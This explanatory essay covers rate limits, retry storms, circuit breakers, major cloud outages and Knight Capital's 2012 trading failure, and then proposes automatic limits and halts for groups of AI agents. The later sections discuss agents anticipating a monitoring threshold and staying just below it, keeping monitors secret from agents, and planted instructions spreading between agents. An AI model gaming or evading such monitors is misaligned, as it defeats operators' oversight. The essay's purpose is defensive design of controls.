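Reconnecting the islands carries its own risk. Operators have to match the islands' voltages, bring their frequencies close together, and close the switch between them when their cycles line up. In July 2021, Iberia and France reconnected while their frequencies still differed by 0.218 Hz, so the cycles lined up only once every 4.6 seconds and stayed within 10 degrees of each other for about a quarter of a second each time. An automatic check made sure the switch closed at a suitable moment, but power still surged back and forth between the two sides for about 30 seconds. The swing was 1,840 MW from peak to peak, nearly three quarters of the flow whose loss had started the emergency.

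## Rate limits and automatic cut-offs in software

When an overloaded computer service refuses a request, the program that sent it often tries again a second later, whereas a house cut off from the power grid adds no demand until the power returns. Engineers therefore have to limit automatic retries as well as the requests that people make. But refusing a request does far less harm than blacking out a street, so services can use these safeguards all day, and companies can test them by deliberately overloading their own systems.

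### The token bucket

A common form of rate limit is the token bucket. Suppose each user of a service has a bucket that holds at most 20 tokens, and the service adds 5 tokens at the start of each second. Every request uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request.

| Second | Tokens available | Requests | Accepted | Refused | Tokens left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
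| 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 0 |

The size of the bucket limits a sudden burst, and the refill rate limits sustained use. With a bucket of 20 requests that refills at 5 per second, a user can make at most 20 + 5*t* successful requests in *t* seconds. If a program goes wrong and a person needs 65 seconds to notice and stop it, the program can complete at most 345 requests in that time, however fast it runs.

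This ceiling applies to each user separately, so it does little when many users act together. Suppose a service can handle 10,000 requests a second and has 10,000 users. If each uses a full allowance of five requests a second, 50,000 requests arrive every second. To rule this out, the operator would have to allow each user only one request a second. On a quiet day with 100 active users, the service would then refuse requests while 99% of its capacity went unused. Operators therefore have good reason to set allowances that add up to more than the service can handle. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook on running reliable services, warns that rate limits often don't reflect the health of the whole service and may not stop a failure that has already begun.

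### How retries multiply an overload

The same chapter shows how a small overload can grow. In its example, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It refuses 100, and the programs that sent them try again a second later, when 10,100 new requests also arrive. The server now receives 10,200 requests and refuses 200, and a second later it refuses 300. The number of refused requests rises every second, even though new requests exceed the server's capacity by only 1%.

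Retries multiply when a request passes through several layers of software. Suppose a web page calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database, and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database is down, the back-end server calls it four times before reporting a failure. The front-end server then tries the back-end server three more times, and the web page likewise retries the front-end server three times. One user click therefore causes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database.

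The multiplication depends heavily on the failure rate. If half of the calls to the database fail at random, one click leads to only 2 calls on average. If 90% fail, it leads to about 10, and if 99% fail, about 47. Retries therefore fix occasional errors with little extra load, but they add the most load when the database can least handle it.

Engineers can limit this by allowing retries in only one layer, which reduces the 64 calls to 4. They can also make programs wait before retrying, doubling the wait after each failure and varying it randomly. If 1,000 programs fail at the same moment and all retry one second later, their requests arrive together, whereas if each waits a random time of up to ten seconds, about 100 arrive each second. Waiting spreads the load but doesn't remove it, so it helps more with a brief overload than with a long one in which new users keep arriving.

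A retry budget does remove load. In Google's example, a program may make 60 retries a minute in total, after which it only reports failures. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the standard software for using Amazon's cloud service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), limits retries with a token bucket. Each retry takes tokens out and successful requests put them back, so programs soon stop retrying when nearly everything fails. One program's own retries can use up a budget, as tianpan.co (2026) describes for an AI agent (an AI system that acts through software tools over many steps) that makes dozens of calls at once.

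### Overloads that outlast their cause

An overload can continue after engineers have fixed what triggered it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) called this a metastable failure. It found that such failures can occur without hardware faults or software bugs, and that the cause is often a feature meant to make the system more efficient or reliable. Brooker (2021), an AWS engineer, thought the paper important but noted that people in control engineering and health care already knew about the problem.

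Suppose a service can do 10,000 units of work a second. A successful request takes 1 unit, and a failed one takes 0.3. Users make 9,000 new requests a second, which the service can handle. Then a short fault makes every request fail, so programs try each request four times, and the service receives 36,000 attempts a second. These failed attempts need 10,800 units, which is more than the service's capacity. Repairing the original fault doesn't help, because the service still uses all its capacity on attempts that fail. If programs tried each request only twice, the failures would take 5,400 units and the service could recover.

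*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a rule for how much load is safe. Let *C* be the service's normal capacity and *w* the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the overload, either by adding work or by reducing capacity. If the normal load is below *C*/*w*, the service always recovers once the original fault is gone. With at most two retries per request, *w* is 3, so a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second is safe below 3,333. If retries are unlimited, no load is safe. The rule is cautious, and many services would recover at loads above *C*/*w*, but recovery is no longer certain.

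Running that far below capacity is expensive, and most operators choose not to. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache, which stores recent answers, and it handles 90% of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle. Its answers then come too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

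The same researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 failures that were, or plausibly were, metastable. They added one from Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable. Retries kept more than half of the failures going. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs started about 45% of them, and sudden increases in load about 35%. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted just over three days. The survey shows that metastable failures are regularly among the most serious outages at large providers. It can't show how often services recover without anyone noticing, because companies mostly publish reports on serious outages.

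Engineers used request shedding in more than half of the cases. In an AWS outage in September 2015, servers kept retrying requests to an overloaded internal service. *Resilience Patterns*, an online engineering handbook, reports that error rates reached 55% and the outage lasted nearly five hours. The overloaded service couldn't accept the commands needed to add capacity, so AWS had to pause requests first.

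Twitter's engineers observed the process while deliberately testing one of the company's core services at peak load. Longer queues of requests filled the computers' memory, so the software spent more time clearing out old data, which slowed the requests and made the queues even longer. Reducing the load three times eventually stopped the decline, but the service didn't meet its target for successful requests again until the engineers restarted it. They measured the load, the queues and the failures throughout, so the test gives stronger evidence about the mechanism than most accounts written after an outage.

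In 2021, Bronson and colleagues described systematically preventing metastable failures that nobody has seen before as an open problem. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models of queues with simulators to predict when a service is vulnerable.

### Refusing requests before the servers fail

Request shedding means refusing some requests to an overloaded service so that it can answer the others. If shedding starts early, far fewer requests have to be refused. Google describes a service that works well at 10,000 requests a second but begins to crash at 11,000. Refusing 1,000 a second, about 9%, might prevent the crashes. Once the crashes start, each server that restarts faces more requests than it can handle and crashes again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before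 the service can recover, which means refusing 91%.

Refusing requests quickly is also better than keeping them waiting. In another of Google's examples, a server needs a tenth of a second for each request, but its queue holds ten times as many requests as it can work on at once. When the queue is full, a request takes 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it waiting. If the wait grows to ten seconds, the user has probably reloaded the page, and any work the server does on the first request is wasted. Some services therefore keep queues short or answer the newest requests first. They can also refuse background tasks before they refuse requests from people who are waiting, or give an answer that takes less computation, such as search results from part of the data.

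The code that sheds requests during an overload rarely runs, so it may not work when a service needs it. Google advises operators to regularly run a few servers near overload to test it. Complicated shedding rules can also refuse requests when there is no overload, so operators need a quick way to switch them off.

### The three-state circuit breaker

A software circuit breaker is built into a program and stops that program from calling a failing service. It has three states.

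1. **Closed.** Requests go through, as current does in a closed electrical circuit, and the breaker counts how many fail.
2. **Open.** When too many fail, the program stops calling the service. It immediately reports an error or uses a fallback, such as an earlier answer it has saved.
3. **Half-open.** After a set time, the program sends a few test requests. If they succeed, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. If they fail, it opens again and the wait starts over.

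The breaker protects the calling program as well as the failing service. If a program handles 100 requests a second and waits five seconds for a reply to each before giving up, it has 500 requests open at any time, and they may use up its memory. An open breaker ends those requests immediately. The half-open state addresses the restart problem that grids have after a blackout, because the service has to handle a few requests before it receives thousands.

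*Resilience Patterns* gives a sample threshold of 50% failures over 20 requests. A much tighter threshold can cause an outage by itself. Suppose 1% of requests normally fail, at random, and the breaker opens if 2 out of 20 fail. The chance of this in any batch of 20 is about 1.7%, so a program that makes ten calls a second would cut off a healthy service about once every two minutes. With the sample threshold, 10 out of 20, this would practically never happen.

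Even a sensible threshold can do harm when only part of a service has failed. Suppose a service splits its customers' records evenly across five computers and one breaks, so a fifth of requests fail. If the breaker opens at a 15% failure rate, the calling program stops all requests and every customer loses service. *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (Brooker, 2022) discusses a compromise that readers suggested, in which the breaker blocks only retries and lets every first attempt through. That keeps the healthy part of the service available, but first attempts alone may overload it.

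### Dividing a service into cells

An operator can limit how many customers a fault reaches by running several complete copies of its system, called cells, and assigning each customer to one of them. With 20 equal cells, a fault that stays in one cell affects 5% of customers. The operator can also install new software in one cell first and wait to see whether it works.

Cells don't necessarily reduce the average harm. If each of the 20 cells fails as often as the single large system would have, there are 20 times as many outages, each affecting a twentieth of the customers. An outage for everyone does become much rarer, but the operator needs spare capacity in every cell, because a busy cell can't use a quiet one's.

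If the operator lets cells share load, an overload can spread between them. Google's chapter describes two clusters of servers, one of which is serving 1,000 requests a second. When the other fails, its traffic moves to the first cluster and raises the load there to 1,200, which is more than it can handle. Any automatic transfer of work carries this risk. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a power failure at a London data centre on 20 October 2026 stopped workloads in one zone, a part of a cloud region that is meant to fail separately. Those workloads then moved elsewhere, and Google recorded problems with multiple services in the region.

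Cells also have to be separate in everything that matters. One shared database, sign-in system or stream of instructions can connect them all again.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google's regions are built much like cells, but a shared stream of data brought them down together in June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's incident report in full. The failure began in Service Control, the software that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota.

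On 29 May, Google added new code to Service Control and installed it one region at a time. The gradual rollout did not expose a fault in the code, because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, someone entered a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle blank fields, so in every region it crashed, restarted, read the policy again and crashed again.

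Google's engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. They used a "red button" to switch off the faulty part of the code, and had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions then began to recover. In larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once, with no randomised delay between attempts, that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. The largest affected region, us-central1 in Iowa, took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

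The outage lasted three hours, and every region except us-central1 was working again after about two, according to Google's preliminary times in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). Some products took longer to recover, and *Google Cloud incident* (2025), from the outage tracker Pingoru, records that Google took almost seven and a half hours to mark the incident as resolved.

The system had no limit on how fast new policies could spread and no randomised delay on restarts. Engineers were at work within two minutes, so a pause of even ten minutes after the first region might well have kept the outage there. Google has promised to spread such data gradually. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests that a missing restart delay is hard to find in tests, because a system rarely runs in the conditions where the delay matters.

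Service Control, the system that enforces limits, caused the outage because Google's cloud refused requests when it couldn't check them. Google says it will make Service Control "fail open", so that requests go through if a check breaks. This is reasonable for a quota, since a few hours without one may do little harm, but it would be dangerous for the check that a user has permission to see the data. Failing open also removes the rate limit during a failure, when a surge of retries is most likely.

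### Amazon, 19–20 October 2025

Amazon's outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, but engineers repaired the original fault in less than three. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence, in Pacific time. At 11:48 p.m. on 19 October, two copies of an automatic program interfered with each other and deleted the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in AWS's Northern Virginia region. Programs there could no longer make new connections to it. Engineers had reconnected some of AWS's own systems by 1:15 a.m. and restored all the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

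AWS's system for managing its physical servers depends on the DynamoDB database. The system keeps a temporary registration, called a lease, for each server and has to renew it every few minutes. While the system couldn't reach DynamoDB, leases gradually expired. When the database came back, the system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that they expired again before it could finish. It then added the failed renewals to its queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it closely fits the definition of a metastable failure because the overload continued after its cause was gone.

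AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the managing computers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease. Together, the two measures ended the overload in 74 minutes, after it had already lasted almost two hours, though AWS's account doesn't show how much each contributed.

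The backlog then moved to the system that tells the network about new servers, and clearing it took until 10:36 a.m. AWS started to relax its limits on new work at 11:23 a.m. and had removed them all by 1:50 p.m. For much of the morning, those limits caused errors when customers tried to start new servers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* says that AWS's summary left open why the outage took so long to resolve. One reason is that engineers had to let work back in slowly.

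An automatic cut-off also made matters worse. AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, regularly test each server and stop using any that fail. That morning they tested new servers before the network connections were ready, so healthy servers alternately failed and passed. The changing results overloaded the testing system, which then took whole groups of servers out of service. These false trips left some applications with too few servers. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped.

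Two of AWS's planned remedies are rate limits. One will restrict incoming work more tightly as the queue grows. The other, which AWS calls "velocity control", will limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed tests. This is in effect a limit on a circuit breaker, and it could apply wherever many breakers might trip at once, including at power plants and data centres.

Dividing the service into regions worked much better than it had for Google. Most of the trouble stayed in Northern Virginia, and servers already running there kept working. But some customers elsewhere could not sign in to AWS's control panel. Some users of Redshift, its data analysis service, could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made Redshift in every region depend on a system in Northern Virginia to check users.

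### Knight Capital and limits at the source

Google's and Amazon's safeguards protected services from too many requests. A firm whose own program goes wrong needs a limit on what the program sends out. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares, had no effective limit of this kind on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

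Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Before 1 August, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, which still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, without retesting the old function. When new orders accidentally activated that function, it kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.

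Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led Knight to make more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

Knight had many controls, but none that would stop the router. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average speed, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. The firm also had no automatic ceiling on its total exposure. Even a $500 million ceiling would have stopped the orders after about three and a half minutes, when the position was less than a tenth of its final size.

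Staff watched the account grow on a screen that didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The system had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too. Price bands would have missed many of the trades, since the SEC linked Knight's orders to price moves of more than 5% in only 75 of the 154 stocks.

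### Pre-trade checks and kill switches

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, after the Flash Crash, to prevent this kind of accident. It requires brokers with direct access to the market to have their systems check each order in two main ways before it goes out.

- **Total exposure.** The systems must block orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, set in advance, for each customer and for the broker as a whole.
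- **Obvious errors.** They must block orders whose price or size is unreasonable, either singly or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

Brokers must also check compliance with other trading rules, keep a written description of their controls, and review those controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify the result.

A check on total exposure has to include unfilled orders. Suppose a customer has a limit of $10 million, holds $8 million of shares and has unfilled orders for another $1.5 million. A new order for $1 million would bring the total to $10.5 million, so the broker should refuse it. If the broker counted only completed trades, it would calculate a total of $9 million and accept the order, along with any number of others sent before the first one was filled. Knight's limits for some of its trading groups had this flaw.

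A simple comparison of the orders entering Knight's router with those leaving it would have exposed the fault, since 212 orders had become millions. In its order, the SEC criticised Knight for lacking such a control immediately before orders reached the market. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but the error arose after them. The safest place for a limit is therefore the last point before a program's actions take effect.

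The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, and Knight had concluded that it was complying. In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first action under the rule. Knight's loss was about 38 times the penalty, so brokers already had a strong financial reason to install these checks.

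A kill switch stops one participant's activity entirely. It protects against faults that the checks miss, because nobody has to know which orders are wrong or why. Knight's engineers spent the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the router kept trading. The firm had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and the SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to do so. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that passed a limit on profit or loss, but it didn't cover the router.

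If a person has to operate the switch, delay is still expensive. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-minute delay would have cost about $50 million. Staff may well hesitate, because stopping everything also stops customers' legitimate orders and can leave the firm with half-finished trades. An automatic trigger is faster but can trip falsely. Firms can make both manual and automatic stops less disruptive by giving each program its own switch, so that stopping a faulty router doesn't shut down the rest of the business. A switch also can't undo trades already made. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions, on which it could keep losing money.

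## Slowing and stopping AI agents automatically

Knight Capital's losses came from one faulty program at one firm, so a single limit in the right place would have contained them. But AI agents can cause trouble that no single firm's limit would catch. Thousands of agents with different owners may react to the same news or to one another, and the result can be harmful even if every agent does what its owner wanted.

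### Proposals for breakers

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, imagine agents buying and selling services from one another in a controlled online market. These Google DeepMind researchers want the market to have circuit breakers that respond to warning signs. Examples are a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of the computing resources, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. (AI researchers also use "circuit breakers" for a training method that blocks a model's harmful outputs, which is a different thing.)

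The response would come in tiers. The mildest would automatically charge the fastest agents more for each transaction or limit their transaction rate, and the strongest would pause all non-essential activity. Activity would resume fully only after someone had identified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. In an emergency, the operator could also slow all dealings between agents or switch off the riskiest functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves.

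Fees are the least familiar of these measures. If each message between agents cost a tenth of a cent, an agent that sent 100 messages to complete a $5 task would pay 10 cents, while one that sent 10 million would pay $10,000. A fee works without detecting a problem first, but it slows only agents that take cost into account. Knight's router would have kept sending orders despite the fee. Tomašev and colleagues concede that such charges have risks and downsides.

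The proposed market is for a future network of agents, and nobody has built it. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a book chapter on the reliability of AI agents, lists automatic interrupts, rollback and system-wide monitoring as open research problems.

Someone also has to be able to operate a breaker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share a platform with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority. An organisation can stop all the agents only in the first setting. In the other two, it depends increasingly on shared rules and public infrastructure.

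### What financial authorities have said

Finance already has some of the necessary controls. American brokers must check orders before sending them to the market, and European rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders. It is still unclear whether AI needs its own halt.

In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a crash, but she did not propose a trigger or threshold. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes. She said trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern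 agentic AI* cites a survey in which 52% of finance firms said they already used AI agents for some purpose. It also reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, had called for tighter safeguards earlier that month because agents are hard for people to oversee.

Breeden's most immediate concern about AI was its use in cyberattacks. In trading, she worried about herding, in which many agents respond to the same event in the same way. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened, citing its scenarios and simulations. Breeden said the Bank was experimenting with simulation methods with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents produce herding.

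The Bank's warnings continued in the autumn. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, feared that trading agents could collude, increase volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers. The committee's November assessment examined what happens when many agents act on similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

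### Trading agents without outside limits

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents built on large language models. None of the 15 papers describes a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. One design takes about four minutes to reach a decision, so it could lose a lot of money before deciding to stop.

Seven of the research teams had released their code, but none of it includes a limit on losses or on the size of a holding that is enforced outside the model. A limit written only into the model's instructions is much weaker, because the model may misread or fail to follow it. One paper describes a stop-loss and a separate agent for checking risk, but its released code contains neither.

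These are research prototypes that suggest trades or test them on past prices. A broker who connected one to an American exchange would still have to apply the usual checks, but those are based on the exposure of each customer and of the broker. If 400 customers each have an agent that sells the 300 shares the customer owns, every order could pass.

### A simulated market

To test what might happen next, Wang and Saxena showed three language models 108 market situations, three times each, and recorded how often each model bought or sold. They then simulated a market in which up to 800 agents traded one stock with those frequencies. In the main tests, the stock's underlying value stayed at $100 throughout the hour. Each agent started with 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, though not all at the same moment. Whenever the price was below $100, other traders bought 80 shares a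 second for each dollar of the gap.

The researchers applied three shocks: a false headline about the company, a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, and one that sells 220,000 over five. The table shows the average of the deepest falls in price. In every row except the first, the market contains 400 agents that trade as DeepSeek's model did.

| Protection | False headline | Selling program | Larger selling program |
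| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| The exchanges' price band and pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| A second source must confirm news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limits on each agent's holding and loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| A freeze on agents' new orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The agents do so much damage because they sell quickly. In this model, the price settles roughly where the other traders buy as fast as everyone else sells. The smaller program sells 200 shares a second, which should push the price about $2.50 below its true value (200/80), close to the 2.6% in the table. After the headline, the 400 agents sell the same 120,000 shares within four minutes, or 500 a second, which implies a fall of $6.25. The rest of the 9.6% fall is probably due to large orders arriving unevenly and to each sale moving the price more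 as volatility rises.

Limit up-limit down, the US rule for individual shares, did little to help. It never paused trading in the 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its price band follows the average price over the previous five minutes, and the agents sold gradually enough for that average to fall with the price.

The freeze worked much better. Once the price falls by more than three times its usual variation within one minute, the freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes, without waiting for the model. Making the model faster didn't work as well. When the agents made a decision every minute instead of every four, the larger selling program caused the price to fall 35.9%. With the freeze and the limits on each agent, the price fell 9.2%, the same as without any agents.

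The results are encouraging, but several of the model's assumptions favour the freeze. The other traders know what the share is worth and never leave the market, whereas many buyers left in May 2010. The agents had no warning in their instructions that a freeze might come, so they couldn't rush to sell before it. The freeze also applied to every agent. If it had applied to only half of the 400, the other 200 might still have caused a crash, since 200 agents with no freeze pushed the price down by at least 5% in 92% of headline runs.

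The simulated market is also small. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the number of AI agent accounts that the American broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, but all 1,500 agents would have to hold the same share and react in the same way.

### Bad instructions that pass between agents

Agents can also spread trouble by acting on a bad instruction and passing it on. Wang and Saxena model this with a branching process like the one for blackouts. If each message has *k* readers, and each reader follows the instruction and passes it on with probability *p*, then one agent affects *k* × *p* others on average, which corresponds to *m* in the blackout model.

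The value of *p* comes from published tests of how often models follow instructions planted in what they read. In one test, the most resistant model did so 10.7% of the time. If each message has ten readers, an affected agent affects an average of 1.07 others (*m* = 1.07) and has a 14% chance of starting a spread that never dies out. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%.

Limiting the number of readers can therefore greatly reduce how far a bad message spreads. With nine readers, *m* is 0.963, and one bad message affects about 27 agents on average, counting the first. With five readers, it affects about two. Making a model ten times more resistant does not reduce the spread if its messages also reach ten times as many agents.

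These figures are probably too high, because an agent may follow an instruction without passing it on. The model also assumes that messages keep reaching new agents, so it describes only the early stage of a spread.

### How much time a limit buys

People may need a long time to work out what a group of agents has done. Suppose agents do damage for three days, and the company running them takes another week to find out that they were responsible. A safeguard that waited for someone to identify the agents would act only after the damage had ended.

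A limit that is always on reduces the damage agents do before the operator stops them. In a hypothetical group of 1,200 agents, each takes 10 actions a minute until stopped. The table compares stopping them after 15 minutes with stopping them after three days.

| Limit | Actions in 15 minutes | Actions in three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 180,000 | 51.8 million |
| One action a minute for each agent | 18,000 | 5.2 million |
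| A shared budget of 200 actions a minute | 3,000 | 864,000 |

The limit on each agent doesn't cap the group's total if the number of agents grows. With 12,000 agents, the group would again take 180,000 actions in 15 minutes, while the shared budget would still allow only 3,000. An automatic halt within 15 seconds would also keep the total to 3,000 without slowing the agents beforehand, but it would have to detect the trouble almost at once.

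Even the shared budget allows a lot of damage in three days. To limit damage from problems that people notice slowly, an operator could also cap the number of actions the group may take before someone has to renew its permission. With a cap of 5,000, a group taking 200 actions a minute would stop after 25 minutes, whether or not anyone had noticed a problem. But people who renew permissions several times a day may stop checking carefully what they are renewing.

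### What to measure and where to set the threshold

A breaker for agents has the same five parts as any other, starting with the quantity it measures. Breakers can measure price in a market and frequency in a power grid, but no single number shows the state of a large group of agents. Transactions may rise because the agents are out of control or because a shop has started a sale. One deletion can do more harm than a million searches, so an operator should at least weight actions by their possible consequences. The freeze in the simulation had a market price available, but a breaker for agents that write software or answer customers would have to rely on weaker signals.

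Monitoring more quantities leads to more false trips. Suppose an operator monitors 20 quantities, each of which gives a false alarm on one day in 100, independently of the others. A breaker that trips on any single alarm will trip falsely on about 18% of days. If it trips only when two or more quantities give an alarm on the same day, false trips fall to about one every two months, but the breaker will miss trouble that shows in only one quantity.

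False trips were common even in the simulated market, because the agents' own trades could move the price enough to trigger the freeze. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model 0.6 times on average, and 400 based on Google's Gemini 2.4 times. If each freeze lasted its full ten minutes, the DeepSeek agents could not place orders for 6 minutes of that hour, and the Gemini agents for 24. Raising the threshold from three to five times the usual variation reduced these times to 2 and 15 minutes. Together with the limits on each agent, the higher threshold still kept the deepest falls within 1.5 percentage points of those in a market without agents.

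Capable agents may also anticipate a threshold, as traders do in the magnet effect. An agent that expects a halt has a reason to finish its most important actions first, or it could stay just below the threshold. A breaker that trips at 1,000 payments an hour won't stop a group of agents that makes 990 an hour, or 23,760 a day. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the details of monitoring secret from the agents. But agents may discover a threshold by trial and error, and secrecy also prevents well-behaved owners from planning for a halt. A rate limit depends less on secrecy, because knowing the limit doesn't help an agent exceed it unless it can open more accounts.

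### What to stop and how to restart

A breaker can make a crash much worse if it forces agents to sell. In the simulated market, the loss limit stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of the value of a full holding. With a stop-loss that instead sold the holding at the same point, 400 of 450 shocks made the price fall by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past their limits, and those agents' sales pushed more past theirs. When many agents hold the same thing, a breaker should stop them from trading rather than make them sell.

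Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. For example, it may have cancelled a customer's hotel booking but not yet made the new one. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending an email that someone has already read, and a payment may be impossible to recover. A halt limits only later actions, so it has to come before the irreversible ones.

It is hard to define what a halt should cover because agents delegate work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an operator who stops an agent must also track and stop the tasks it has handed to others. If one company's service rejects a request, an agent may also be able to send it to a competitor within seconds. On the open internet, the third of Reid and colleagues' settings, nobody has the authority to stop both services.

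The restart rule has to deal with a backlog of work and outdated plans. If 1,200 agents all resume at once, they may overload the services they use, so it is safer to restart a few first, as a software circuit breaker does. Each agent should also check the current situation before continuing, because the price it meant to pay or the file it meant to edit may have changed. Tomašev and colleagues want analysis before a full restart. That is sensible for a small group of agents, but an analysis that took a week could keep a whole market closed for that long.

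### Which tools suit agents

**Limits at the source** are the best starting point. They don't have to detect anything, and software companies already use them routinely. They should apply outside the model, at the last point before an action takes effect, which is where Knight needed a limit. The simulation suggests that limits on single agents are not enough. When each agent split its sale into four orders spread over four minutes, 200 agents no longer caused a crash after the headline, but 400 agents still did in every run. In that market, selling has to stay below about 400 shares a second (5 × 80) to keep the price within 5% of its value. Only a shared limit can guarantee this for any number of agents.

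**Compulsory delays** suit actions that can't be undone. If every large payment waits 20 minutes and the operator discovers a fault within 15, it can cancel all of them. The delay has to be longer than the time needed to discover the fault, so it won't help with faults that take days to find. Delays also add up when each step depends on the one before, so ten steps with a 20-minute wait each add 3 hours and 20 minutes. Operators should therefore delay only the few steps with serious consequences.

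A fixed 20-minute delay doesn't prevent herding, because orders that would have arrived together still arrive together. Varying the timing helps more. When each simulated agent had its own interval between decisions, from one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of headline runs instead of all of them. But 600 agents still caused a crash in 97%.

**Threshold halts** are most useful where a good measure exists, such as a price, a loss or an amount spent. Elsewhere, they are better as a backup for trouble that gets past the limits. The freeze was the most effective single control in the simulation, though partly because the agents didn't know it was coming. The milder tiers are the most promising part of Tomašev and colleagues' design, because a false alarm does much less harm if it slows a few agents for ten minutes than if it pauses all of them.

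**Isolation** protects against problems nobody has foreseen, because it doesn't depend on recognising them. Tomašev and colleagues would divide their market into compartments and route requests between them through a monitored gateway. The same idea kept most of Amazon's 2025 outage in one region. But agents are useful largely because they can act across many systems, and each permitted connection can also spread a failure.

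Compartments can also share a weakness. Of the 15 designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 used models from the GPT-4 family. Agents that use the same model may all react to a headline in the same way, even if they never exchange a message. Using different models helps somewhat, but a simulated market whose agents used a mix of three models still crashed after a headline in 92% of runs with 200 agents.

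Isolating faulty agents works against bad instructions, which spread only through agents that follow them. It doesn't stop agents from selling because the price is falling, since none of them is faulty. Wang and Saxena conclude that only controls on what connects the agents, such as a market halt, can stop this selling from spreading.

### Objections and replies

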